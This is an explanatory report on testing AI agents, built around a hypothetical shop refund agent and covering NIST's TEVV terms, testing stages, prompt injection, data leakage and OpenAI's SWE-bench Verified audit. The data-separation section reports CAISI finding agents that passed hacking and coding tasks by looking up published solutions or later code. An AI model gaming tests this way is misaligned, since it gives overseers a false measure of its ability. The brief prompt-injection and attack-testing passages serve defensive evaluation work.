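# Testing AI systems during software development: data separation, permitted actions, prompt injection, rollback and NIST's TEVV expectations

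## What testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean for an AI system

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out whether an AI system meets its objectives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the phrase in most of its writing on the subject. NIST is a federal agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and contributes to technical standards, but does not license or ban products. Its web page *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the agency's TEVV work to the late 1960s, when NIST began to measure automated fingerprint identification.

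Testing gets harder when an AI system acts on its own. If a program only drafts replies to customers, a person reads each draft and can catch mistakes before sending it. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, sends the reply itself and may also send money. The example from here on is a hypothetical refund agent at an online shop. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds of up to $100 on its own and passes requests for larger refunds to staff.

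### The four words

The definitions come from the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline that NIST published in July 2025 as groundwork for an international standard.

Evaluation is any determination, in numbers or words, of whether and how far something meets a set of criteria, as long as the evaluator has documented both the criteria and the method. Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures a defined characteristic by a strictly specified procedure that somebody else could repeat. Running the refund agent on 200 stored requests and counting the correct decisions is a test, and so is sending it 500 requests at once to see whether it slows down. Interviewing customers about how the agent treated them is evaluation but not a test in NIST's sense.

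Verification and validation are two purposes of evaluation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, the written account of what it should do. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The same kind of test can serve either purpose, depending largely on where the test cases come from. To verify the agent, the team tests it on requests they write from the refund policy. To help validate it, they use requests from the shop's real mail, with correct answers supplied by experienced staff.

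Machine learning uses some of these words differently, which causes confusion. NIST points out that "test data" in AI often means any input that the model did not see in training, even if it isn't used for evaluation. "Validation set" is more confusing because it usually means the data that developers use for tuning, which has nothing to do with validation in the sense above. NIST was still inviting comment on how to define the four terms when it released a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August 2026.

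### Meeting the specification and failing the customer

Suppose the refund agent's specification has three rules. The agent may refund only orders delivered in the past 30 days. It may pay no more than $100 without approval. If an email contains no order number, it must decline the request and ask for the number. The team writes 300 test requests based on these rules, and the agent handles them all correctly, so on this evidence it meets its specification.

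Then the shop releases the agent. Of 1,000 refund emails in the first week, 350 contain no order number, because customers who bought without an account received the number only in a confirmation email, which many have deleted. If 280 of those 350 people are entitled to their money, the agent turns all 280 away, as specified. Another 3,000 test requests written from the same rules would not have exposed the problem, since the fault lies in the rules. The team would have found it by reading a week of real mail before writing the tests, or by asking the staff who used to answer that mail.

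The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the agent breaks the third rule and looks up orders by the sender's email address. Customers might like this and rate the agent highly in a satisfaction survey. But the order number also served as a rough identity check, so the agent would now pay out to anyone who can imitate a customer's address. The survey would miss this problem, which checking the agent against its specification would catch at once.

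Validation also requires knowledge that verification does not. According to NIST, whoever validates a system has to know the use case, the context and the requirements of the particular organisation. A company that sells models knows far more than this shop about its model but very little about the shop's customers, so its test report, however thorough, can't replace the shop's own validation. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of its guidance on AI risk, recommends as best practice that the people who verify and validate a model be separate from those who build and use it. In a team of four, that may only mean that someone other than the author of the agent's instructions writes the test cases.

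### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that produces outputs. An AI system is the model together with everything that puts it to work, and in the refund agent that comes to six parts:

- the model, which the shop rents from a supplier;
- the prompts, which are standing instructions to the model and include the refund policy;
- the tools, four in this case: read an email, look up an order, issue a refund, send a reply;
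- the permissions, which fix what each tool may do, such as the $100 limit;
- the data sources, here the order database and the shop's policy pages;
- the surrounding software, which carries text between the model and the tools and keeps the log.

The model only produces text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as a refund of $40 on a certain order. The surrounding software reads that text and passes the request to an enforcing layer, which is ordinary code that allows or refuses each action. If the layer allows the refund, the payment service issues it, and the software returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the software stops it.

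Changing any of these parts can change a test result, whether the change is a new sentence in the prompt, a clearer tool description or a different refund limit. A test score therefore applies to a specific release configuration, the exact combination of model version, prompts, tool definitions, permissions, retrieval data and settings that the team tests and releases together. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, left agent evaluations out of a guide to good practice partly because the evaluator has to consider the design of the software around the model and the set-up of the closed test environment, as well as the agent's reliability.

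Testing only the model can give a misleading picture of the whole system's security. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to evaluate system security but tests only the model. Its findings would not reflect system security because they would leave out areas such as the infrastructure. A tester might send the refund agent's model 1,000 improper requests for large refunds and see it decline every one, while the password for the payment service sits in a log file that half the company can open and the payment service has no limit of its own. The test result would be accurate but provide almost no evidence about whether the shop's money is safe. A model-only test can also make a system look less secure than it is, because a model that an attacker can easily mislead may do little damage if an enforcing layer refuses every payment above $100.

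### Why AI systems are harder to test than ordinary software

Ordinary programs also have erratic bugs, vague requirements and suppliers who change their products. These problems are more severe in AI systems, mostly because of three properties.

A language model's outputs can vary between runs on the same input. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random, so the same email can lead to a refund one day and a refusal the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produced different outcomes. The tests covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with each task repeated five times. Rewording a request without changing its meaning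 could also make an agent fail.

For someone running a refund agent, the pattern of failures matters as much as their number. If the agent always fails on orders paid by gift card, the shop can send those orders to staff, but it can't do this if the agent fails on different orders each time. Two such agents can have the same average score, and a single run of the test set will not show the difference, so the number of runs is itself a design decision. The Princeton researchers also read the full records of what agents did on a customer-service benchmark and found that the most common failure across all models was a wrong charge or refund. They call their findings preliminary and drew them from a small set of benchmarks, with models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may well do better. However, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over that period, so a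 more capable model is not necessarily more reliable.

The specification is incomplete because the written policy covers only the cases its author thought of. A tester can list the kinds of value that each field in a website's refund form will accept, but an email can contain anything, such as two requests at once, a photograph of a broken vase or a complaint about a different shop. An appendix to NIST's 2023 guidance lists the difficulty of "determining what to test" among the ways AI risks differ from those of traditional software.

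Some requirements are also hard to measure. The shop wants its agent to be courteous. It could count apologies, which would give a reproducible figure that has little to do with courtesy. Surveying customers would come closer to measuring courtesy, but it would cost more and give a less precise answer. NIST describes this as a trade-off between reliability (getting the same reading twice) and validity (measuring the right thing). Engineers usually deal with complexity by testing a system's components separately. That works less well here because a model's behaviour is hard to predict, and so is its effect on the components connected to it. Component tests are still worth running on the enforcing layer and the tools, which are ordinary code, but someone also has to test the agent as a whole.

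The refund agent sends its text to a model on a supplier's computers. If the supplier retrains or replaces that model, the agent may behave differently even though nobody at the shop has edited a line of code. Conventional software also depends on suppliers, but a developer can usually keep an old copy of a library and compare the new code with it. Nobody can compare the billions of numbers inside two versions of a model and work out how the refunds will differ. NIST warns in the same appendix that even unintentional changes during training may fundamentally alter performance.

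Test results therefore go out of date. Changes in customers and products would cause this even if the model stayed the same, but a change of model can make a result invalid immediately. The practical answer is to record the exact model version with every result, use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and rerun the tests whenever the version changes.

### Four terms for the tests ahead

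A data partition is a portion of the data that the team reserves for one purpose, either training, tuning or testing. If test data gets into training or tuning, the system is tested on questions it has in effect already seen, and its score overstates how well it will handle new ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's own testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, keeps its test data away from the models it measures for this reason.

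A boundary test checks how a system behaves at, just inside and just outside the limit of what it may do. In such a test, the refund agent should pay requests for $99.99 and $100.00 and pass a request for $100.01 to staff.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the instructions are in material the system reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Models are vulnerable because they receive the operator's instructions and everyone else's text in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. The refund agent reads mail from strangers, so any message could contain an injection.

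Rollback means returning to an earlier release configuration after a new one causes problems. It does not reverse actions the new version has already taken, such as paying out money. This report calls reversing those actions undo. Both need to be tested before release so that problems, such as old prompts that no longer work with the new database, are found before an incident.

### NIST's framework and its four functions

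NIST's general guidance on this subject is its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which it is now revising. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any kind of AI system. The practical part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. NIST cautions that the actions under them are not a checklist and not necessarily a fixed sequence.

Govern covers the policies, roles and lines of responsibility that support the other three functions. At the shop, that includes who may approve a release and who answers for a wrong refund. Map establishes the context, including the system's purpose, its users and what could go wrong, and provides the basis for an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Reading the real mail would have been part of map. Most TEVV work falls under measure, which covers testing before deployment and regularly in operation, with a statement of how uncertain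 the results are. Under manage, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has found and measured, including stopping a system that does not behave as intended and recovering from incidents.

Readers looking for NIST guidance now have to search for two names for the same technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and doesn't require agencies to change older documents. NIST now describes "super intelligence (SI) evaluation programs" whose titles still contain "AI". ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's centre for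 AI evaluation, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but the federal term also covers the refund agent.

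## Which tests belong at which stage of development

After its agent turned away 280 customers in one week, the shop writes a new specification. The new agent still reads customers' emails and looks up their orders, but it no longer requires an order number. It may refund up to $200 per order on its own and up to $1,000 with staff approval, and it leaves anything larger to the staff. It may never change a payout account, meaning the card or bank account that receives the refund. This last rule partly replaces the order number as an identity check, because someone who imitates a customer's email address can at most trigger a refund to the real customer.

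### Three rules as testable statements

"Up to $200 per order" sounds precise, but two testers could read it differently. Suppose a customer with a $400 order asks for $150 back in the morning and another $150 in the afternoon. Neither refund exceeds $200, but together they do. The team has to choose one reading, decide where the tester will look for the answer and settle how many breaches it will tolerate. It arrives at these statements:

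1. For every order, the refunds that the payment service pays without a recorded approval add up to no more than $200.00.
2. The payment service pays a refund that takes an order's total above $200.00 only if the log already holds a staff member's approval of that order and that amount. No refund from the agent takes the total above $1,000.00.
3. After any series of emails, every order has the same payout account as before, and all the money went to that account.

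A tester can check all three statements in the payment records and the order database, without relying on what the agent wrote to the customer. The second statement also makes clear, as the original rule did not, that an approval for $400 does not cover $450.

The shop can require zero forbidden payments because the enforcing layer can refuse every one, whatever the model produces. It can't require the agent to pay every customer who is entitled to a refund, because that depends on how the model interprets an email. The shop needs to set a minimum rate for this instead, such as the right decision on at least 95% of real requests.

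### From design to retirement

At the design stage the team has nothing to run, so it tests the written rules. The head of customer service answers 50 real emails using only those rules and notes each case where they give a wrong answer or none. About 17 of the 50 emails would have lacked an order number, so an hour or two of this work would have exposed the fault in the first version.

Next the team collects past emails, adds the correct answers and splits them into separate sets. Two experienced staff label the same 100 emails separately. If they often disagree, the policy is unclear and test scores based on their answers will mean little. The tester also checks that the data includes rarer cases, such as gift cards, and that no test email is also in the tuning data.

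Component tests come next. Developers write unit tests for the tools and the enforcing layer, each checking one small piece of code by itself. They can test the amount check on all 100,001 amounts from $0.01 to $1,000.01, which takes a computer seconds. Nobody can list every possible email, so the team tests the prompt and the model on a fixed set of emails with simulated tool results, and counts how often the model names the right tool and amount.

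Integration tests check for faults in how parts of the system work together. If the order database stores amounts in cents and the refund tool expects dollars, a $45 refund becomes a request for $4,500, although both parts passed their own tests. The software may also pay a $150 refund twice if two emails about one order arrive together and it checks both requests before recording either payment. The developers send such pairs several hundred times because the fault may appear only occasionally.

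The whole-system stage tests the complete release configuration in full conversations, using a closed copy of the shop's systems. Separate checks can all pass and still miss a fault that none of them covers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a military example in which a security team looks only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but neither examines whether doctored input could cause the AI model to make an unsafe movement. At the shop, the developers might confirm the refund limits and the staff might confirm that replies are polite, while nobody notices that the agent gives one customer's order details to another.

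Attack testing comes next, because its results depend on every tool and permission in the final configuration. A tester poses as a hostile customer and tries attacks such as prompt injection. The agent then handles a small share of real mail in a staged release, while staff compare its decisions with their own. After full release, staff keep reading samples, and the team turns each incident into a new test case.

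Teams easily forget to test what happens when an agent is retired. A retired agent may still have a working password for the payment service, so a developer should try the password and check that the service rejects it. A $600 refund still awaiting approval on the agent's last day also has to reach a person.

| Stage | What the team tests | Who tests | What blocks progress | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
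| Requirements and design | Whether the written rules give the right answers to real emails | Head of customer service | A rule that nobody can turn into a testable statement; a common request that the rules get wrong | Specification with a test beside each rule |
| Data | Right answers, coverage, separation of partitions | Tester and two experienced staff | Test emails in the tuning data; frequent disagreement over answers | Dated list of each partition's contents and who may open it |
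| Component | Tools and enforcing layer alone; prompt and model on fixed emails | Developers, using the tester's emails | Any failure in ordinary code; a model score below the pass mark | Results with model and prompt versions |
| Integration | Units, timing, repeated requests and error messages | Developers | A double payment, a lost request, a mismatch of units | Log of the exchanges between parts |
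| Whole system | Complete conversations in a closed copy | A tester who did not write the prompt; customer service staff | Any breach of the three statements; too few right decisions | Report that names the release configuration |
| Pre-release attack testing | Whether hostile emails can make the agent break its rules | Someone outside the development team | Any attack that breaks one of the three statements | Each attempt, its aim and its result |
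| Staged release | Decisions on a share of real mail; the rollback procedure | Customer service staff and a developer | More wrong refunds than before; a rollback that fails | Daily results and the name of whoever approved each increase |
| Operation | Samples of real conversations; reruns of earlier tests | Customer service staff and the tester | A breach, after which staff switch off the refund tool | Incident log, with a new test for each incident |
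| Retirement | Whether the agent has lost its access; whether open cases have reached staff | A developer, with a check by the accounts department | A password that still works; a request with no owner | Signed closing list and stored logs |

Testing does not always follow the order in the table. For example, if an attack tester finds that the agent can be manipulated into revealing other people's addresses, the fix may be to narrow the order-lookup tool, which returns the work to the design stage.

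### NIST's phases and the independence of testers

NIST's *Appendix A*, the part of the AI Risk Management Framework that describes who does what, divides TEVV work into four broader phases:

- In design, planning and data work, the task is to validate the assumptions behind the system's design, its data collection and its measurements, relative to the setting where people will use it.
- In development, which NIST equates with model building, the tasks are model validation and assessment.
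- In deployment, they include validating the system and its integration in production, recalibrating it where necessary, and checking user experience and compliance with legal, regulatory and ethical requirements.
- In operations, they include monitoring, periodic updates and tests, recalibration by subject experts, tracking of incidents and errors, detection of unexpected properties, and processes for redress and response.

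For the refund agent, the first phase covers the first two rows of the table, and the development phase covers much of the component row. Most testing between component tests and full operation falls under deployment. The list omits attack testing and retirement, so a team using it as a plan would have to add both. Work can still start early, since NIST says that teams can plan tests as part of the design.

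The same appendix advises that, ideally, the people who verify and validate should be different from those who test and evaluate, which is a separate distinction from the one between builders and checkers. Since testing is one of the main ways to verify anything, a workable reading is that one person runs the tests and reports the results, and another decides whether those results show that the agent meets its specification and serves its customers. The person who built a test set will have trouble seeing what it lacks. If the tester reports 300 right answers out of 300, the head of customer service can ask which kinds of customer the 300 emails leave out.

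A small company can manage this with a developer, a tester and a head of customer service who signs the release. The head of customer service needs access to the logs, because otherwise signing is a formality that relies entirely on the tester's word. NIST's *Outline* (2025), which defines testing and evaluation, lists resources and support for assessors alongside their independence.

### Every change, every night or every release

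Ideally the shop would run every test after every change. Suppose each email takes the agent a minute and costs 4 cents in model fees, and the test computer handles 20 emails at a time. The main test set has 300 emails, and the team runs each one five times because outputs vary. Those 1,500 runs cost $60 and take 75 minutes. The team makes 12 changes on an ordinary day, so testing every change this way would cost $720 and take 15 hours.

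The team sorts its tests by cost. On every change, it runs all the code tests, which take seconds and cost almost nothing, and tests the agent once on each of 40 emails, which takes two minutes and costs $1.60. The tests of the $200 and $1,000 limits belong in this group because they are cheap and important. The email test should not require a perfect score. If the agent is right 98% of the time on each email, it gets all 40 right in only about 45% of attempts, so requiring a perfect score would block more than half of all harmless changes.

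The 1,500 runs happen at night. If the score drops, any of the day's 12 changes could be the cause. The team can find it by testing the version halfway through those changes, then repeating the step on whichever half contains the drop. This takes at most four more rounds if the drop is large enough to distinguish from random variation.

Before a release, the team runs 1,000 emails ten times each, which costs $400 and takes a little over eight hours. Staff then read 200 of the conversations at six minutes each, which takes 20 hours, and an attack tester may need a week. At this stage people's time is scarcer than money to run the model, so nobody does this work nightly.

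The number of possible test cases also grows quickly as features are added. Four ranges of refund, five payment methods, six reasons, three languages and the presence or absence of an order number give 720 combinations, or 3,600 runs if each is tested five times. Adding two more features with four values each raises the total to 57,600 runs and the cost from $144 to $2,304. NIST warns in its outline of this combinatorial explosion and of limited time and money. Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2 million public AI models, recommended in its 2025 comment on the outline that evaluators direct resources to the applications with the highest stakes. The recommendation concerned whole fields of use, but it also applies within a single agent, where a $900 refund warrants more test cases than a question about opening hours.

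### Changes that call for new tests

A nightly run can miss a change that affects only how the system responds to attacks, or one that makes the tests' expected answers wrong, so the team agrees in advance which tests each kind of change will trigger.

| Change | What can go wrong at the shop | What to rerun | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any decision or reply may differ, including resistance to attack | All tests that involve the model, including attack tests | Unit tests of the tools and the enforcing layer |
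| Edited prompt | A sentence about generosity to regular customers also loosens decisions on late returns | The 40 emails at once; whole-system and stored attack tests before release | Unit tests of the code |
| New tool | A tool that changes delivery addresses gives a thief a new aim | Tests of the tool and its joins; whole-system tests; new attack tests | Unit tests of the older tools, if their code is the same |
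| Wider permission | With a limit of $300, staff no longer catch mistakes between $200 and $300 | Boundary tests; decision tests in the new range; attack tests | Tests of reading and reply quality, if the prompt is the same |
| Refreshed retrieval data | The return period falls from 30 days to 14, so old test answers are wrong | Corrected answers first, then all cases that depend on the policy; a check of new pages for planted text | Unit tests of the code and the limits |

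Wider permission is the easiest of these changes to underestimate, because the developer may change only one number. The model's error rate on payments between $200 and $300 may be the same as before, but staff no longer check those payments before they go out.

Other changes, such as a supplier's unannounced update to its model, come from outside the shop. Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation that is either periodic or prompted by an event, and the shop needs both. The table covers the events the shop knows about, and rerunning the pre-release tests every month helps to catch the others.

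### Is AI testing a branch of software testing?

Much of this plan comes from ordinary software engineering. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued for this approach in 2024. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post on the agency's website, Spring and Bawa reason that AI systems are software, so AI TEVV must be part of software TEVV, which engineers have practised for more than four decades.

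They respond to three supposed differences between AI and conventional software. On safety, they point to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish. On reliability in unfamiliar situations, they note that car braking software already has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. On unpredictability, they reply that race conditions are also intermittent, and that in 2021 a change of one or a few bytes in network input could give an attacker control of a machine running the web server NGINX. They accept that AI requires some adaptation, but nothing drastic, and they want organisations to avoid building a duplicate testing process.

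The refund agent supports much of this. The two simultaneous payments of $150 are a race condition, and a team that treated its agent as entirely new might study the model and never look for one. The argument about unpredictability is weaker. Spring and Bawa invoke Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property. It is still possible to establish a property of one particular program, as the shop did by trying all 100,001 amounts. There is no comparable way to establish how a language model will treat every email.

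NIST's outline says that unit and integration testing are often hard to apply to AI systems or need adapting. When software is well divided into components, passing tests of the components and their connections is strong evidence that the whole system works. That evidence is weaker when one of the components is a model. The outline adds that a system that works well in one evaluation may do worse where people interact with it differently. For the shop, a failed component test is a sound reason to stop, but a passed test of the model is weak evidence that the agent works. NIST also draws on software methods, and plans to include worked examples that use the V-model, which pairs each stage of design with the tests that check it. NIST still lists the TEVV text as a draft outline, so the standard is some way off.

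Hugging Face raises the opposite objection in its comment, arguing that AI evaluation is wider than TEVV and also includes benchmarking, safety evaluations, exploratory testing, studies of real-world impact and attempts to measure underlying abilities. Part of this disagreement is about words, since NIST's definition of evaluation covers most of these activities. The company also describes traditional software testing as a check of deterministic outputs against specifications, but the Therac-25 shows that this is too simple. Its practical point is still sound. A team that takes TEVV to mean "check the agent against the specification" will skip exploratory testing, in which a tester investigates anything that looks odd, and could miss another fault like the order-number rule.

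### What field testing adds

NIST has tried combining these approaches in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, to plan meals and to plan travel. Each task had three levels of testing. "Model testing" used a fixed list of prompts and, despite its name, tested the application rather than the model alone. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes, but within NIST's test environment.

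Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. NIST (2025) gives these results for three of the applications:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
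| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each row is a different application doing a different task, so the rows do not form a ranking. The levels within a row also used partly different questions. Even so, a team that relied on fixed prompts alone would have seen the lowest risk score of any level for two applications and the highest for the third.

Annotators found no problem with application B's response quality in the scripted conversations, but field testers gave it a risk score of 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. At every level of testing, annotators also judged whether information was out of date. All three applications did worse on this question in field testing than in model testing.

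Application C's results are harder to explain. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the application may have struggled with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not have reflected real use. The first explanation can't account for the whole gap, because the annotators' own risk score for basic functionality also differed between levels, from 9.00 in the scripted conversations to 1.88 in the field tests. The prompts are a plausible cause, since all eight concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, while field testers could plan any meal they liked.

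These results are suggestive at best. Greenberg and colleagues had questionnaires from only 19 field testers and did not calculate the uncertainty, and they caution that some of the high scores came from small samples. Human judgement was also hard to standardise. In 111 of 741 judgements made before calibration, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. Field testing also does not replace attack testing, because ordinary users rarely try to steal anything.

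The shop can use this method cheaply with its own staff. It gives 20 employees from the warehouse and the accounts department an invented purchase and a complaint, and asks each to write five emails, in their own words, to the agent in the closed test copy. Reading the 100 conversations takes about ten hours. Some employees will leave out the order number, ask for two refunds at once or reply to the wrong message, which a tester working from the specification might never think to do. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026 for organisations that want a more formal process.

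## Keeping training, tuning and test data apart

The shop wants a test score that predicts how its agent will handle next week's emails. If the team has already used some of the test emails, the score can be too high, and the team can't tell that from the score alone. The team therefore divides its stored emails into data partitions before anyone writes a prompt.

### What each partition is for

Training data changes the model itself. A shop that rents its model may have no training data unless it pays the supplier to fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it on the shop's own emails. But emails that a developer pastes into the prompt as worked examples have much the same effect, as do past emails in the retrieval index, the searchable store from which the software fetches text for the model. The team should count both as training data.

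The team uses tuning data to choose between versions. For example, a developer tries a prompt, looks at the failures, edits the prompt and tries again. The 300 emails that the shop runs every night are tuning data, even if everyone calls them the test set, because the team changes the agent in response to the nightly score. So are the 40 emails that the shop runs after every change.

Teams use test data to decide whether to release a system. The shop's test data is the 1,000 emails that the team runs through the agent before a release. These emails are useful only as long as nobody has adjusted the agent to suit them.

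### How test data leaks

Customers who get no reply often send the same email again. If one copy is in the tuning data and the other is in the test data, the agent is tested on a question the team has already tuned it to answer. A follow-up that quotes the first email in full has the same effect.

Different emails from one customer can also be too similar to split between tuning and test data. A man who returns shoes every month describes the same kind of order in the same words, so an agent tuned on his March email will probably do better on his April email than on a stranger's. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study of tissue images that had the same patients in its training and test data, although its claim was about new patients.

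Preparing the data before splitting it is another common mistake. Suppose emails about gift cards are rare, so a developer makes five copies of each to give a small sorting program enough examples. If the developer splits the emails at random after that, copies of the same email end up in both the training and test data. A subtler mistake is filling in missing order values with an average from the whole collection, which lets the test data influence the training data.

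A random split also mixes up dates, so an agent can be tuned on later emails than the ones it is tested on. If the shop recalled a faulty kettle in August and tuned its prompt on August emails, the agent will handle July's kettle complaints better than it could have in July. The records an agent looks up can also reveal later events, which is easy to miss. Suppose a test email from 10 March asks for a refund that staff paid on 14 March. If the test copy of the order database shows today's records, the agent will see the staff's decision when it looks up the order. The team has to restore each order to its state when the email arrived.

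People can also put test emails into the system by hand. A developer who sees the agent fail on an email may paste that email into the prompt as an example, or somebody may load the whole customer-service archive into the retrieval index, including the staff's replies to the test emails. *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed Even Though You Swore* (2026), an engineering blog post, says that leakage mostly builds up through small decisions that seemed reasonable at the time.

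Repeated tuning against one test set inflates the score even if nobody copies test data. Suppose developers write 20 prompts that each give the right decision on 80% of all mail, and compare them on the same 300 emails. Chance typically moves each score by about two points. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. The developers pick that prompt and report 84%, but its accuracy on new mail is still 80%.

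Finally, an agent can find the answers while the test is running. In late 2025 NIST's evaluation centre, CAISI, searched the logs of its earlier agent tests for such cases. In at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, an agent had succeeded by looking up published solutions on the internet. In at least 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, an agent had succeeded by looking up later versions of the code, which contained the fix. These rates would barely change a score, but they are minimums, and more capable agents may find more shortcuts. The refund agent could also find answers during a test if its search tool could reach the staff's old replies.

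### What leakage does to a score

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test emails have leaked. The agent gets 297 of these right (99%), but only 560 of the 700 clean emails (80%). The reported score is 857 out of 1,000, or 85.7%. This overstates the agent's accuracy on clean emails by 5.7 percentage points, which is the leaked share times the gap between the two scores (0.30 × 19).

The difference looks larger when counted in errors, because the shop would expect 143 wrong decisions in every 1,000 emails based on the report but will get 200. With the same leakage, an agent that is right on only about 93.3% of clean emails would reach the shop's 95% pass mark.

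Removing only some of the leaked emails does not solve the problem. If the team finds 150 exact copies but misses 150 paraphrased ones, the remaining 850 emails still give a score of about 83.4%. The team should report the clean score and the number of clean emails, since fewer emails mean a wider margin of error.

A higher score on leaked emails than on clean ones does not prove that leakage caused the difference. The leaked emails may be easier, for instance because requests that customers send twice tend to be short. The cause matters when the team decides what to fix, but either way the clean emails are the better guide to how the system will perform on new mail.

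### Leakage in scientific research

Leakage was a problem long before language models. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, across 17 fields, in which researchers had reported errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. Every review reported leakage among the problems, and together the reviews identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

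Kapoor and Narayanan also did a case study of research that predicts civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those papers had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

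The survey does not show what share of all papers have leakage, because the reviews were not a random sample. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their total a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. They studied predictive models, mostly much simpler than a refund agent. Still, their eight types of leakage include duplicates, early preparation of data, mixed dates and repeated individuals, and the shop could easily make any of these mistakes.

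### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024. Each problem comes from a bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the bug report and the code and proposes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The bug reports and the human-written fixes are on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data.

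OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February. To look for leakage, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three other models about every problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the correct fix and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model graded how much inside knowledge each answer revealed, and the strongest cases were then checked to see whether GPT-5 had given too much away.

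All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some problems. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. This is strong evidence that the models had seen test material in training, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count of affected problems.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specifically named setting that the bug report did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. The shop can run a similar check by adding ten emails that can't be answered correctly from the information the agent is given. For example, the right answer might be a refund of exactly $37.40 that a staff member promised by phone.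 An agent that gives several of these amounts correctly has almost certainly had access to the answers.

OpenAI's audit covered the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was tests that reject correct solutions. The 59.4% figure therefore measures faulty problems, not leakage, but faulty tests and leakage make each other worse because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a correct new solution fails.

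OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same method found fewer and milder signs of leakage. But OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so a benchmark with little leakage can still be a poor test.

### Checking the separation step by step

The order of these steps matters because splitting the data or searching for duplicates late can't repair a test that has already influenced the agent.

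1. Split the raw emails by customer and date before processing them. The shop has 6,000 stored emails and picks 1 July as the dividing line, which puts 4,200 emails in training and tuning and 1,800 in testing. About 500 of the earlier emails come from customers who wrote again after 1 July. The team discards these 500 rather than the later emails, so that the test still includes returning customers. The split will miss a customer who writes from two addresses, or a couple who both complain about one parcel.

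2. Record a hash for each partition. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file, and changing a single character in the file changes it. An auditor can compare hashes to confirm that the team tested on the emails it had set aside. Hashing each email separately also reveals exact copies in other partitions. A hash can't show who has read a file, and one altered word is enough to hide a copy.

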